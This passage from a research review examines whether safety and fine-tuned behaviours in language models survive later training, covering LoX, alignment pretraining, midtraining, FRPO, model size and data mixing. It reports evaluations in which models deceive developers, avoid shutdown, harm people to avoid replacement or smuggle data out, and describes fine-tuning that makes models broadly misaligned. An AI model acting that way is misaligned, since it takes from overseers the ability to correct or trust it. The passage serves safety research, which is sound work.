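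A gap of 18 points is about three times its standard error on 100 requests, so chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs is harder to judge, but the paper gives 11% elsewhere for what appears to be the same set-up as the 15% result, which suggests an uncertainty of several points. The two final rates are not enough to calculate retention, but Perin and colleagues found that versions with more safety training had a smaller increase in unsafe answers, so the result does not come only from a safer starting point.

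The choice of later data mattered at least as much as the amount of safety training. Tripling the safety data to 65,600 examples did not make the behaviour robust in general. The resulting model answered 11% of harmful requests after later training on mathematics, 32% after Alpaca and 52% after Dolly.

To find out why some versions stayed safer, Perin and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's weights. They broke this difference into directions and measured how much of the total change lay in the largest few. Mathematics training lowered this share in every version, and lowered it most in the versions that lost the most safety. This suggests that later training weakens safety by diluting a few important directions.

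They then strengthened those directions without any further training:

new weights = base weights + safety change + 1.25 × (the part of the safety change in its six largest directions)

The six directions therefore end up at 2.25 times their original strength. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered after each kind of later training.

| Later training | Original safety training | With strengthened directions |
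|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| Examples that give the model an obedient new identity | 84% | 42% |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 63% | 9% |

The method, called low-rank extrapolation or LoX, did little harm to the model's performance. Accuracy after mathematics training was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it, and the helpfulness score after training on Dolly was slightly higher with LoX.

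These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that stronger alignment reverts faster, because a stronger version of the same weight change lasted longer, even when the later examples directly opposed it. Perin and colleagues found that their method moves the model to a flatter region, where small changes in the weights affect safety less. This fits the damage formula given earlier, in which sharper curvature means more harm. However, their method strengthens a few directions instead of adding training examples, and extra examples may or may not produce the same flatness.

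### Alignment data in pretraining

If pretraining has a lasting influence, one solution is to put the desired behaviour into the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Alignment Pretraining*, training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a tempting choice and behaves well. For another, they added documents in which the AI behaves badly. They trained a control model without either set of documents.

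The models answered questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding shutdown. On questions related to the invented documents, the control model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with the good examples chose it 9% of the time. On other questions, the rates were 40% and 6%.

Both models then went through the same post-training, which included about four billion tokens of SFT followed by DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the control now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the other model still chose it 9% of the time. The gap had narrowed from 36 points to 25, mainly because the control improved. This comparison is approximate because the prompts used before and after post-training differed.

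Pretraining did not always determine later behaviour. The model pretrained with the bad examples started at 51%, worse than the control, but had a lower rate than the control after post-training. If models simply moved back towards their pretrained behaviour, it would have ended up worse than the control. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

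To test elasticity directly, Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless data, a mixture of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, with the same settings as their earlier SFT. They found that the models' rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their levels at the end of post-training, with no sign of the reversion that Ji and colleagues had predicted.

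This does not show that early alignment data made the behaviour durable, because the control held steady too. The control is more informative because post-training had moved it away from its pretraining level. The model with the good examples was at 9% both before and after post-training, so reversion would not have been visible.

The later training may also have been too similar to the models' earlier training to change them much. The multiple-choice questions had already appeared in midtraining, and the Python examples came from the same family of data as the post-training, so the models probably had little new to learn. Training on news articles or medical records might have changed them more.

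The same models had stayed stable through hundreds of millions of harmless tokens, but they all became broadly misaligned when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. This spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment, and no kind of pretraining consistently protected against it.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the good examples appeared. Including them throughout pretraining took about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents and led to a rate of 13.2% after post-training. Adding only 500 million tokens at the end of base-model training led to 15.2%. Starting late with about a tenth of the data worked nearly as well, at least before any further training.

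### Why midtraining seems to last in one study and fade in another

Midtraining is a way to start early that takes less compute. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) begin with a "model spec", a document that describes how a model should behave and why. They train the base model on many invented documents that discuss the spec, then fine-tune it on conversations that show the behaviour. The documents are meant to teach the reasons, so that the model applies the behaviour in situations the conversations don't cover.

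In a small demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were fine-tuned on the same examples, which expressed preferences among cheeses. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to love of American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second became more pro-American in its political opinions.

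In a more serious test, Li and colleagues had the model act as an email agent that discovers it may soon be replaced and has a chance to do harm to prevent this. Qwen3-32B misbehaved in 54% of cases before the training, 14% after fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, and 7% after both midtraining and fine-tuning. They did not test how later training would affect these gains.

de la Fuente and Conmy did, in the experiment on the philosophy of impermanence described earlier. The model with fine-tuning alone lost up to 88% of its improvement, and the midtrained one up to 39%. Both models came from Li and colleagues and went through identical later training.

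The difference is large, but earlier training may not be the reason for it, because the midtrained model also received more training on the philosophy in total. A fair test of timing would give the other model an equal amount of extra fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone could approach the combined method's results on Qwen3-32B when they used up to 80,000 examples with reasoning. Nobody has checked whether that much fine-tuning would also make the behaviour last as long.

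The midtrained model also didn't start out better in every respect. In a separate measurement, it misbehaved in 4.3% of cases on average, compared with 12.3% for the other model. This advantage came entirely from the scenarios about smuggling data out, where it never misbehaved and the other model did so in 20% of cases. In the murder scenarios, it misbehaved more often than the other model, at 8.7% compared with 4.7%.

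The size of both losses also depends on how the later training is done. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training each model's existing adapter, which in another comparison removed more of the behaviour than adding a fresh adapter or updating all the weights at a low learning rate. Each curve also comes from only one seed, so the gap between 88% and 39% could be considerably wider or narrower in a repeat.

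OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) looks less encouraging. It reports an attempt to apply the approach of Tice and colleagues to a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy was midtrained on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on documents about badly behaved ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and question answering through SFT and RL, with no safety training.

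The effect that remained depended on the test:

- **Multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues:** The copies came out in the expected order, with smaller differences than Tice and colleagues had found. The differences were smaller still on questions less closely related to the documents.
- **Conversations:** The copies with good and bad examples scored about the same on most tests. Both matched or beat the copy that had skipped midtraining.
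- **Tasks in which the model acts as an agent:** The average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

After reasoning training, a clear difference remained on the multiple-choice questions, so OpenAI's description of the effects as tending to disappear is too strong for those questions. It may also be wrong for the other tests, because the midtraining may never have affected how the model acted as an agent. In that case, the training failed to generalise and there was no behaviour to decay.

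The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Li and colleagues trained a model on documents and then on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and de la Fuente and Conmy measured how much of the combined effect survived. OpenAI used only documents. Li and colleagues found that neither stage alone came close to the effect of both, so OpenAI's model may have had little behaviour to lose. The documents also differed, with one set explaining the reasons behind a spec and the other telling stories about AIs making choices.

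The later training also differed. De la Fuente and Conmy used generic requests, whereas OpenAI used a full course of reasoning training, including RL, which probably changed the model more. Even the midtrained Qwen model lost over a third of its improvement after training on generic requests, and longer or harsher training might have removed the rest.

The timing of other training data may also matter. The behaviour survived when de la Fuente and Conmy mixed generic examples into the original fine-tuning from the start, but adding similar examples afterwards largely removed it.

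### Original training designed to last

Developers can also try to make a behaviour durable through how they train it. In an OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Examples targeting these traits made up 5% of its reinforcement learning (RL) data, and the rest was standard. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests of good behaviour than one that received the same amount of purely standard RL.

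They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and measured how far its scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1. For comparison, they gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had not yet been through RL.

| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after RL with beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
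| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

On the medical tests, where the bad advice directly opposed the desired behaviour, the RL model's score fell only slightly less than the other model's. On the three broader tests, it fell by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.36 for the other model. The RL seems to have done more to limit the spread of the damage than to reduce it on the medical tests.

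The comparison does not show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because the other model had no RL. Any large amount of RL might have had the same effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. They used a fairer comparison when they tried to corrupt the models with prompts instead of training. An instruction to give poor medical advice lowered the average score of the model with standard RL from 0.395 to 0.144, and that of the model with beneficial traits from 0.455 to 0.336. This suggests that the traits themselves add some resistance to prompts, but it does not show that they add resistance to changes in the weights.

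Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, build durability into the training objective. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward of the model as it is now. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), maximises the average reward of the worst model that later training could produce within a set distance:

maximise over π: the minimum of E_Q[reward], over all models Q with KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

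Here π is the model in training, Q is a possible later version of it, and ρ is the largest allowed change, averaged over prompts. The objective can be used without knowing what the later training will be. In full, it also includes the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

It would be impractical to try every possible Q, but the inner problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the model should maximise

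−λ × log E_π[exp(−reward ÷ λ)]

A smaller λ gives more weight to the worst answers. As λ grows very large, the expression becomes the ordinary average reward.

Suppose one model always gets a reward of 0.8, while another gets 1 on 80% of attempts and 0 on the other 20%. Both average 0.8, so ordinary RL treats them as equally good. With λ = 0.5, the first model still scores 0.8 under the new objective, but the second scores only 0.59.

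The second model is more fragile because later training can make its bad answers more common. If they rise from 20% to 50% of attempts, its average reward drops to 0.5, and a shift of that size has a KL divergence of only about 0.22. The first model has no bad answers for later training to amplify. In practice, every model assigns some probability to bad answers, so the method can reduce this risk but not remove it.

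Sabbaghi and colleagues trained several Qwen2.5 models and a Mistral model for safety, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with many settings. Safety scores fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew. Helpfulness also fell, and nearly collapsed at a divergence of about 0.3 per token. This relationship is clearer than the one Padmanabhan and colleagues found for instruction following.

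FRPO preserved safety substantially better than other methods after later training on instructions or mathematics. It also helped preserve mathematical skill. When Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then on code, the FRPO model's mathematics accuracy was 22% higher than that of a model trained with GRPO, the standard RL method that FRPO modifies. Because the later training in these experiments was unrelated to the original behaviour, they are more relevant to ordinary decay than the tests with bad medical advice. FRPO requires no extra computation, but developers have to use it during the original training.

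### Does the type of later training explain the disagreement?

Sorting the comparisons by later training removes some of the conflict.

| Study | Change to the original training | Later training | Effect on durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perin and colleagues | More safety examples | Unrelated | Lasted better |
| de la Fuente and Conmy | Midtraining added | Unrelated | Lasted better |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | Robust objective | Unrelated | Lasted better |
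| Tice and colleagues | Alignment data in pretraining | Unrelated | Little loss with or without it |
| Tice and colleagues | Alignment data in pretraining | Harmful advice | No consistent benefit |
| Ji and colleagues | More examples of the behaviour | Opposing | Lasted less well |
| Perin and colleagues | Strengthened weight directions | Opposing | Lasted better |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | RL that included beneficial traits | Harmful advice | Lasted better, but the comparison model had no RL |

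No study of unrelated later training found that stronger original training made a behaviour fade faster. The only such finding comes from later training that opposed the behaviour, plausibly because contradictory examples have the strongest effect on models that have learned the behaviour best. Elasticity therefore gives developers who worry about decay under unrelated training little reason to limit safety training.

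The type of later training cannot be the whole explanation, because the results with opposing and harmful training also conflict with each other. It may also matter what the original training strengthened. Ji and colleagues added more examples of a single style or type of answer, which could make a model more confident without making the behaviour less sensitive to changes in the weights. LoX appears to reduce that sensitivity, and FRPO aims to reduce a similar one directly. If this is the important difference, extra examples will make a behaviour last longer only when they also make it less sensitive to such changes.

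To separate these explanations, researchers could teach the same behaviour to copies of one model in different amounts, then train every copy both on an unrelated task and on opposing examples, moving the weights about equally far in each case. None of these studies did this. Perin and colleagues came closest, but they varied the number of safety examples only before mathematics training, and used opposing examples only on the model trained on the most safety examples.

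## Do larger or longer-pretrained models keep fine-tuned behaviours better?

Larger models do not reliably keep fine-tuned behaviours better. Some researchers found that larger models forget less, others that they forget more, and others saw no difference. Much of this disagreement comes from how they set the learning rate and measured forgetting. Most of them also tested abilities learned in pretraining, which may fade differently from fine-tuned behaviours. Very long pretraining may make a model more fragile, but nobody has measured whether its fine-tuned behaviours then decay faster under unrelated training.

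### Two early studies with opposite answers

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) worked mainly with image classifiers. They fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise five categories of image, such as birds and cats, then trained them on five others, such as dogs and ships. Accuracy on the first five fell by about 6.5% in a model with 5.7 million weights, but by less than 0.5% in one with 86.7 million.

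They trained each model at many learning rates and looked for the best old-task accuracy at each level of new-task accuracy, because a single learning rate might suit some sizes better than others. They also checked whether pretrained models forgot less only because they had learned the first task better, by cutting the first round of fine-tuning short so that the pretrained models were no more accurate than models trained from scratch. The pretrained models still forgot less, and the advantage grew with size. Among the models trained from scratch, size made no clear difference.

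One possible reason is that larger pretrained models represented different kinds of picture more separately, so training on dogs would disturb less of what they had learned about birds. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) also found that making networks wider strongly reduced forgetting, and Tirumala and colleagues found that larger language models tended to forget less of the text they had memorised.

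Ramasesh and colleagues measured a fine-tuned skill, so their result is more relevant here than most later ones. But even their largest model was tiny by language-model standards. In their main test, each task also had its own output layer, so training on the second task could not overwrite the first task's layer, whereas a language model uses one output layer for everything. Larger models still forgot less in a test with a shared output layer, but the experiments on language models were preliminary.

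Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained BLOOMZ, a family of instruction-tuned language models, on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text and writing a headline. Averaged over the five stages, the model with 1.1 billion weights lost 9.5% of its starting score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, while the model with 7.1 billion weights lost 18.4%.

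Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more because they started higher and all the models ended close to random guessing. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Over the whole sequence, the smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%, losing 12% and 23% of their starting scores. But the smallest model had little to lose, since it started only 2.2 points above guessing. It lost all of that margin, and the largest model lost 92% of its margin above guessing.

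On reading comprehension, where questions also have four options, the ranking depends on the measure. The last column of this table is (score after − 25) ÷ (score before − 25).

| Weights | Score before | Score after | Share of score lost | Share of lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8 | 27.3 | 26% | 0.19 |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7 | 30.1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 3 billion | 48.3 | 31.4 | 35% | 0.27 |
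| 7.1 billion | 48.8 | 33.1 | 32% | 0.34 |

The smallest model lost the smallest share of its score but also kept the smallest share of its lead, so the data don't show that larger models forget more.

These tests mostly measure pretrained ability, but instruction tuning had also improved reading comprehension. Luo and colleagues give the largest model's reading comprehension score before instruction tuning, 38.3%, so we can calculate retention. It is −0.49, which is negative because the model ended below that score.

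The amount of training also differed between model sizes. All the BLOOMZ models had the same learning rate, but the smallest probably took twice as many steps because it ran on half as many processors with the same batch size on each.

### Newer results from chat models

*RL's Razor* (2025) is mainly about why RL forgets less than SFT, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also repeated one SFT experiment at three model sizes. They trained the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on chemistry questions, varying the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. Like Ramasesh and colleagues, they compared the best trade-offs each size could reach.

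The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at all three sizes. Models that reached high accuracy in chemistry always lost a substantial amount of general ability. The measure of general ability combined six tests, and only IFEval was devoted to following instructions. A 12-point difference between two sizes on IFEval would change a plain average of the six by only two points. The experiment is good evidence about general ability, but it could have missed an effect of size on instruction following.

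In CapTrack, Thede and colleagues measured many behaviours separately in seven chat models from three size groups: 4 billion weights, 8 to 14 billion, and 70 to 80 billion. They found no clear relation between size and the loss of refusals, instruction following or formatting. The clearest exception was citing sources, where smaller models lost more after SFT. Citation scores fell by 4.6 to 8.2% depending on the model family, mainly because models cited the wrong source more often.

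A few other losses were also concentrated in the small and medium models, which more often refused requests with missing information, covered less of what an answer should contain, and broke required output formats. But size and model family are hard to separate here. Gemma had some of the largest losses and has no version in the 70-to-80-billion-parameter group, so its losses could only appear in the small and medium groups. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so its total size may not be comparable to an ordinary model's.

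Two comparisons from earlier sections are more direct evidence about fine-tuned behaviour, and in both the larger model did worse. In the Qwen2.5 runs by Padmanabhan and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model had higher retention on IFEval than the 7-billion one, both after training on the news (0.70 against 0.37) and after training on the biomedical texts (0.93 against 0.77). In the OLMo 2 runs by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the 13-billion model started 9 points above the 7-billion one on IFEval but ended slightly below it, and its higher starting score can't explain why it ended lower.

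Two pairs of models are not enough to show that size is harmful. Padmanabhan and colleagues also chose the learning rate at which each model learned the most, so the 7-billion-parameter model may have had harsher training. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a few billion extra parameters protect instruction following.

### The Pythia models and the amount of later training

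The largest apparent benefit of size is in *A Deafening Silence* by Han, Song and Park (2026). They trained Pythia, a family of base models built for research, on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much worse the models became at predicting English and computer code. They were measuring the loss of pretrained ability, since base models have no fine-tuned behaviours to lose.

The loss is in nats, the unit of cross-entropy computed with natural logarithms. A rise of 0.1 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. A rise of 3.1 nats cuts that probability to about 1/22 of its earlier value.

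| Weights | Learning rate | Korean tokens per weight | Rise in loss on old text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 3.11 |
| 160 million | 0.00003 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| 410 million | 0.0001 | 0.099 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.47 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| 12 billion | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

When trained at the same learning rate, the smallest model lost 1.45 nats to forgetting and the largest lost 0.10, a 14-fold difference. The smallest model lost 3.11 nats in another run, 31 times as much as the largest, but that run had collapsed at a high learning rate.

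The learning rate may also explain much of the drop in forgetting between the models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights. In a separate test on code, raising the 410-million model's learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.0001 quadrupled its forgetting, from 0.08 to 0.32 nats. If the 1.4-billion model responds similarly, its forgetting in the Korean test would fall from 0.47 nats to about 0.12 at the lower rate, almost the same as the 6.9-billion model's.

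Model size had no consistent effect when Han and colleagues trained the 410-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter models at the same learning rate. The larger model forgot less after training on Korean (0.47 nats against the smaller model's 0.66), about the same after code (0.083 against 0.080) and more after mathematics (0.056 against 0.043).

Smaller models also received more later training per weight. Every model was trained on the same 40 million tokens, so the smallest received about 70 times as many tokens per weight as the largest. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison cannot separate this from the effect of size. They describe forgetting in the large models as "deferred rather than absent", because it increased with longer training. Between 40 and 160 million tokens, it rose from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.04 to 0.08 nats in the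 12-billion-parameter one.

The word "deferred" is only partly justified. Nearly all of this rise came by 80 million tokens, after which the curves were almost flat, perhaps because the learning rate was falling. At 160 million tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had been trained on almost as much Korean per parameter as the 1.4-billion-parameter model had at 40 million, yet it had forgotten less (0.31 against 0.47 nats). But it also had a lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show whether size itself helped.

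Comparing models at equal tokens per weight is useful for finding out why large models forget less. But a hospital with 40 million tokens of notes has the same amount of data whichever model it chooses, so it needs to know how much fine-tuned behaviour each model would lose after training on 40 million tokens.

The Korean results may not apply to fine-tuned behaviours, because part of the loss came from a vocabulary mismatch. Korean text rarely contains the tokens needed for English and code, and the output weights for those tokens drifted during training. Freezing the most affected output weights removed about a third of the forgetting in the 410-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter models. When the later data was Alpaca's English instructions, freezing the whole output layer removed less than 3% of it.

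### When pretraining lasts very long

The effects of model size and pretraining length are hard to separate, because developers often train every model in a family on the same text. The Pythia models were each pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 160-million-parameter model and 25 for the 12-billion-parameter one. If more pretraining per parameter makes fine-tuned behaviours easier to lose, small models could lose more of them even if size itself has no effect.

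Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found signs of such an effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Its developers had released copies saved during pretraining, and the team fine-tuned these to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for each.

More pretraining always improved the base model. After fine-tuning, however, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and question answering. On these measures, it was only about as good as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

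The saved copies came from one pretraining run with a changing learning rate, which could have affected the result. To rule this out, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, bringing the learning rate down to zero in every run. They then changed the finished models in two ways:

- **Random noise:** They added noise of a fixed strength to the weights. The more pretraining a model had received, the more the noise damaged its ability to predict ordinary web text.
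- **Fine-tuning:** They trained the models on mathematics, code or question answering at a fixed learning rate. Again, the damage to the original ability grew with the length of pretraining.

Longer pretraining increases the damage that later changes to a model's weights cause, which Springer and colleagues call "progressive sensitivity". At first, pretraining improves the model faster than it increases this damage, so the changed model still benefits. Past some point the balance reverses, and extra pretraining leaves the changed model worse. That point comes sooner when the changes to the weights are larger.

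They explain the effect with a simple two-layer network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Suppose the *n*th feature has strength σ, and later noise has variance γ² in a network of width *d*. In the idealised case, learning that feature before the noise arrives changes the final loss by

2*d*γ²σ − σ²

The first term is the extra damage that the noise can do once the network relies on the feature, and the second is the improvement from having learned it. If 2*d*γ² is 1, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the final loss by 6, and learning one of strength 2 lowers it by 2, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Longer pretraining adds more of these weak features.

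A lower learning rate can reduce the damage, but it may also prevent the model from learning the new task well. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each new task, very long pretraining worsened web-text prediction after training on four of the six tasks they show, and it worsened performance on the new task itself for two of the six.

The effect did not appear in models of 7 billion weights with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. This may mean that larger models are less prone to it, or only that these had not been trained for long enough. A 7-billion-weight model trained on 3 trillion tokens gets about 430 tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B's problems began at about 2,500. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, got almost 1,900 per weight, so the question matters for models that people fine-tune in practice.

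Ramasesh and colleagues found the reverse in image classifiers: longer pretraining reduced forgetting in every case they tried. Both findings could be right if their classifiers had not yet reached the point where extra pretraining becomes harmful. The two groups also ran different tests. Ramasesh and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned skill survived a second round of fine-tuning, whereas Springer and colleagues tested how well pretrained abilities survived the first round and how well the model learned the new skill. Ji and colleagues ran the closest test on language models. They found that larger models and models with more pretraining lost fine-tuned behaviour faster at first, but the later training in their test opposed that behaviour instead of being unrelated to it.

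### What a fair comparison would require

The studies differ both in what faded and in how they chose learning rates.

| Study | Weights | What the researchers tested | Learning rate | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | 5.7–86.7 million | A fine-tuned skill with images | Many rates at each size | Less forgetting |
| Luo and colleagues | 1.1–7.1 billion | Mostly pretrained ability | Same at every size | Larger share of score lost |
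| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3–14 billion | Mostly pretrained ability | Many rates at each size | No change in the trade-off |
| Thede and colleagues | 4–80 billion | Pretrained abilities and fine-tuned behaviours | Same at every size | None for most behaviours |
| Han and colleagues | 0.16–12 billion | Pretrained ability | Best for learning Korean at each size | Less forgetting |

The best learning rate usually falls as models grow. In the Pythia experiments it was ten times lower for the largest model than for the smallest. Training every model at the same rate can therefore make the comparison unfair, because that rate may be low for a small model but high for a large one. Using the best rate for each size avoids this problem but gives the larger models smaller steps. It is best to train each size at several rates and compare retention between models that have learned the new task equally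 well, as Ramasesh and Shenfeld did when measuring old abilities.

The models being compared should come from one family and have the same number of pretraining tokens per weight. Researchers should test them both after the same total amount of later training and after the same amount per weight, since the two tests may give different results. They should compare retention rather than the raw fall in score. None of these studies met all these conditions for a fine-tuned behaviour.

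These results still need checking in larger models. Apart from CapTrack, none of the studies in the table tested a model with more than 14 billion weights. Some openly available models have more than a trillion, and the companies behind the most capable models generally don't publish their sizes. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their account of forgetting holds at that scale. Luo and colleagues suggest that very large models may need smaller changes to learn a new task, which would help them keep earlier behaviours, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test this.

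## How does the mix of later training data change the loss?

Mixing a small share of earlier training data into later training can prevent much of the loss, but it mainly protects the abilities that the data exercises. In one experiment, adding general data after a model had learned a narrow trait restored the model's general ability but erased nearly all of the trait. Resemblance between the original and later data seems to matter less. Refusals even held up slightly worse when the safety examples resembled the later task.

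### When the later task resembles the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, needed to know exactly which safety examples a model had seen, and companies rarely publish this. They therefore built their own chat models from the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, using 52,000 ordinary conversations and a set of harmful requests with safe replies. They chose the safety examples in three steps:

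1. They ran every safety example and every example of the later task through a chat model without safety training, and recorded its representation of each one (the list of numbers it computes at the last token of the answer).
2. They calculated each safety example's average cosine similarity to the later task. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
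3. They trained one copy of the model on the most similar safety examples, one on the least similar and one on a random selection, using either 1,000 or 5,000 examples.

Hsiung and colleagues then trained each copy on a harmless task, either the Alpaca instructions or SAMSum, a set of 16,000 messenger conversations with summaries. They also tested copies trained without safety examples, which answered 63% (7B) and 71% (13B) of harmful requests before the later task. These rates are the baseline needed to calculate retention. The table covers the copies with 5,000 safety examples.

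| Model | Later task | Unsafe answers, similar safety data | Unsafe answers, dissimilar safety data | Retention, similar | Retention, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 44.7% | 39.7% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 7B | SAMSum | 39.0% | 35.7% | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 52.8% | 48.7% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | SAMSum | 80.3% | 70.0% | −0.17 | 0.02 |

(Retention is approximate, because the published starting rates for these copies are averages over four later tasks.)

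The copy with similar safety data did worse in all eight comparisons, including those with 1,000 examples. The gaps ranged from 3 to 10.3 points and averaged about 6. The largest, which is the paper's headline figure, comes from the 13B model after SAMSum. By then both copies had lost nearly all the effect of their safety training, and they had started about 6 points apart.

The random selection should have fallen between the other two, but it did worst in three of the four Alpaca comparisons. Judging by the published rates, there were about 300 test requests, so each rate has a standard error of up to three percentage points. The effect is probably in the reported direction, but its size is uncertain.

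Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety examples close to the later task cover too narrow a range, so the model overfits to them. Another possible reason is that some Alpaca requests resemble the safety requests but come with helpful answers, so training on them mildly opposes the safety training. This would explain the Alpaca results better than the SAMSum results, since summarising a conversation is not much like answering a dangerous request.

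The narrowness of the later data seems to matter more. The researchers sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by representation and drew 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists. Training on these harmless examples raised the unsafe-answer rate of the 7B model with 5,000 random safety examples from 7% to 73%, compared with 41% after training on all of Alpaca and 67% after training on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Developers usually make more passes through a very small dataset, which may explain part of the difference between the list examples and the whole of Alpaca.

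### Rewriting documents as requests and replies

If plain documents weaken instruction-following because they contain no instructions, one remedy is to change their form. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, turn each sentence of a document into small exercises in the chat format. Their method needs neither the base model, which some companies withhold, nor an outside database. Software that analyses grammar finds the phrases in a sentence and the relations between subject, verb and object. For the sentence "The museum bought a painting in May", the exercises would look like this:

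- **Masked token:** The request shows the sentence with one token missing, and the reply supplies it.
- **Masked phrase:** The request leaves out a whole phrase, such as "in May", and the reply supplies that.
- **Relations:** The request asks for the facts in the sentence, and the reply is (museum, bought, painting). A reverse exercise asks for the sentence, given the facts.

The model trains only on the replies, as in ordinary instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried each kind of exercise on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with both full fine-tuning and adapters. They used one collection of news articles and one of scientific papers. They then asked questions about the documents and scored the answers by their overlap with reference answers.

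The exercises beat plain next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons. The largest difference was for Llama with full fine-tuning on the news articles, where plain training cut the score from 34.7 to 0.2 and the exercises raised it to between 35.5 and 36.8. That collapse happened in a single run, and without the three comparisons that involve it, the exercises' average advantage is only about a quarter of a point. The five comparisons in which the exercises did worse all came from Llama with adapters, where plain training on the news scored 37.2 and masked tokens scored 28.1.

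Zhang and colleagues did not run IFEval or any other direct test of instruction-following. A model has to follow the question to answer it, so the collapse to 0.2 probably reflects a loss of instruction-following, but smaller changes in the score could come from changes in knowledge or phrasing. Keeping the chat format could plausibly protect instruction-following, but the evidence for this is still weak.

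### How much pretraining data is enough?

Replay, a more direct approach, mixes old training data into the new. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much old data this requires. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text, then trained them on 12 kinds of specialised text, including computer code, emails and mathematics problems. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of replayed web text from 0 to 5%.

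They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on web text, at the point where the model predicted unseen text of the new kind best. Their formula is

loss after = loss before + *A* × *D*^β ÷ [(1 + *Bp*) × *N*]^α + *E*

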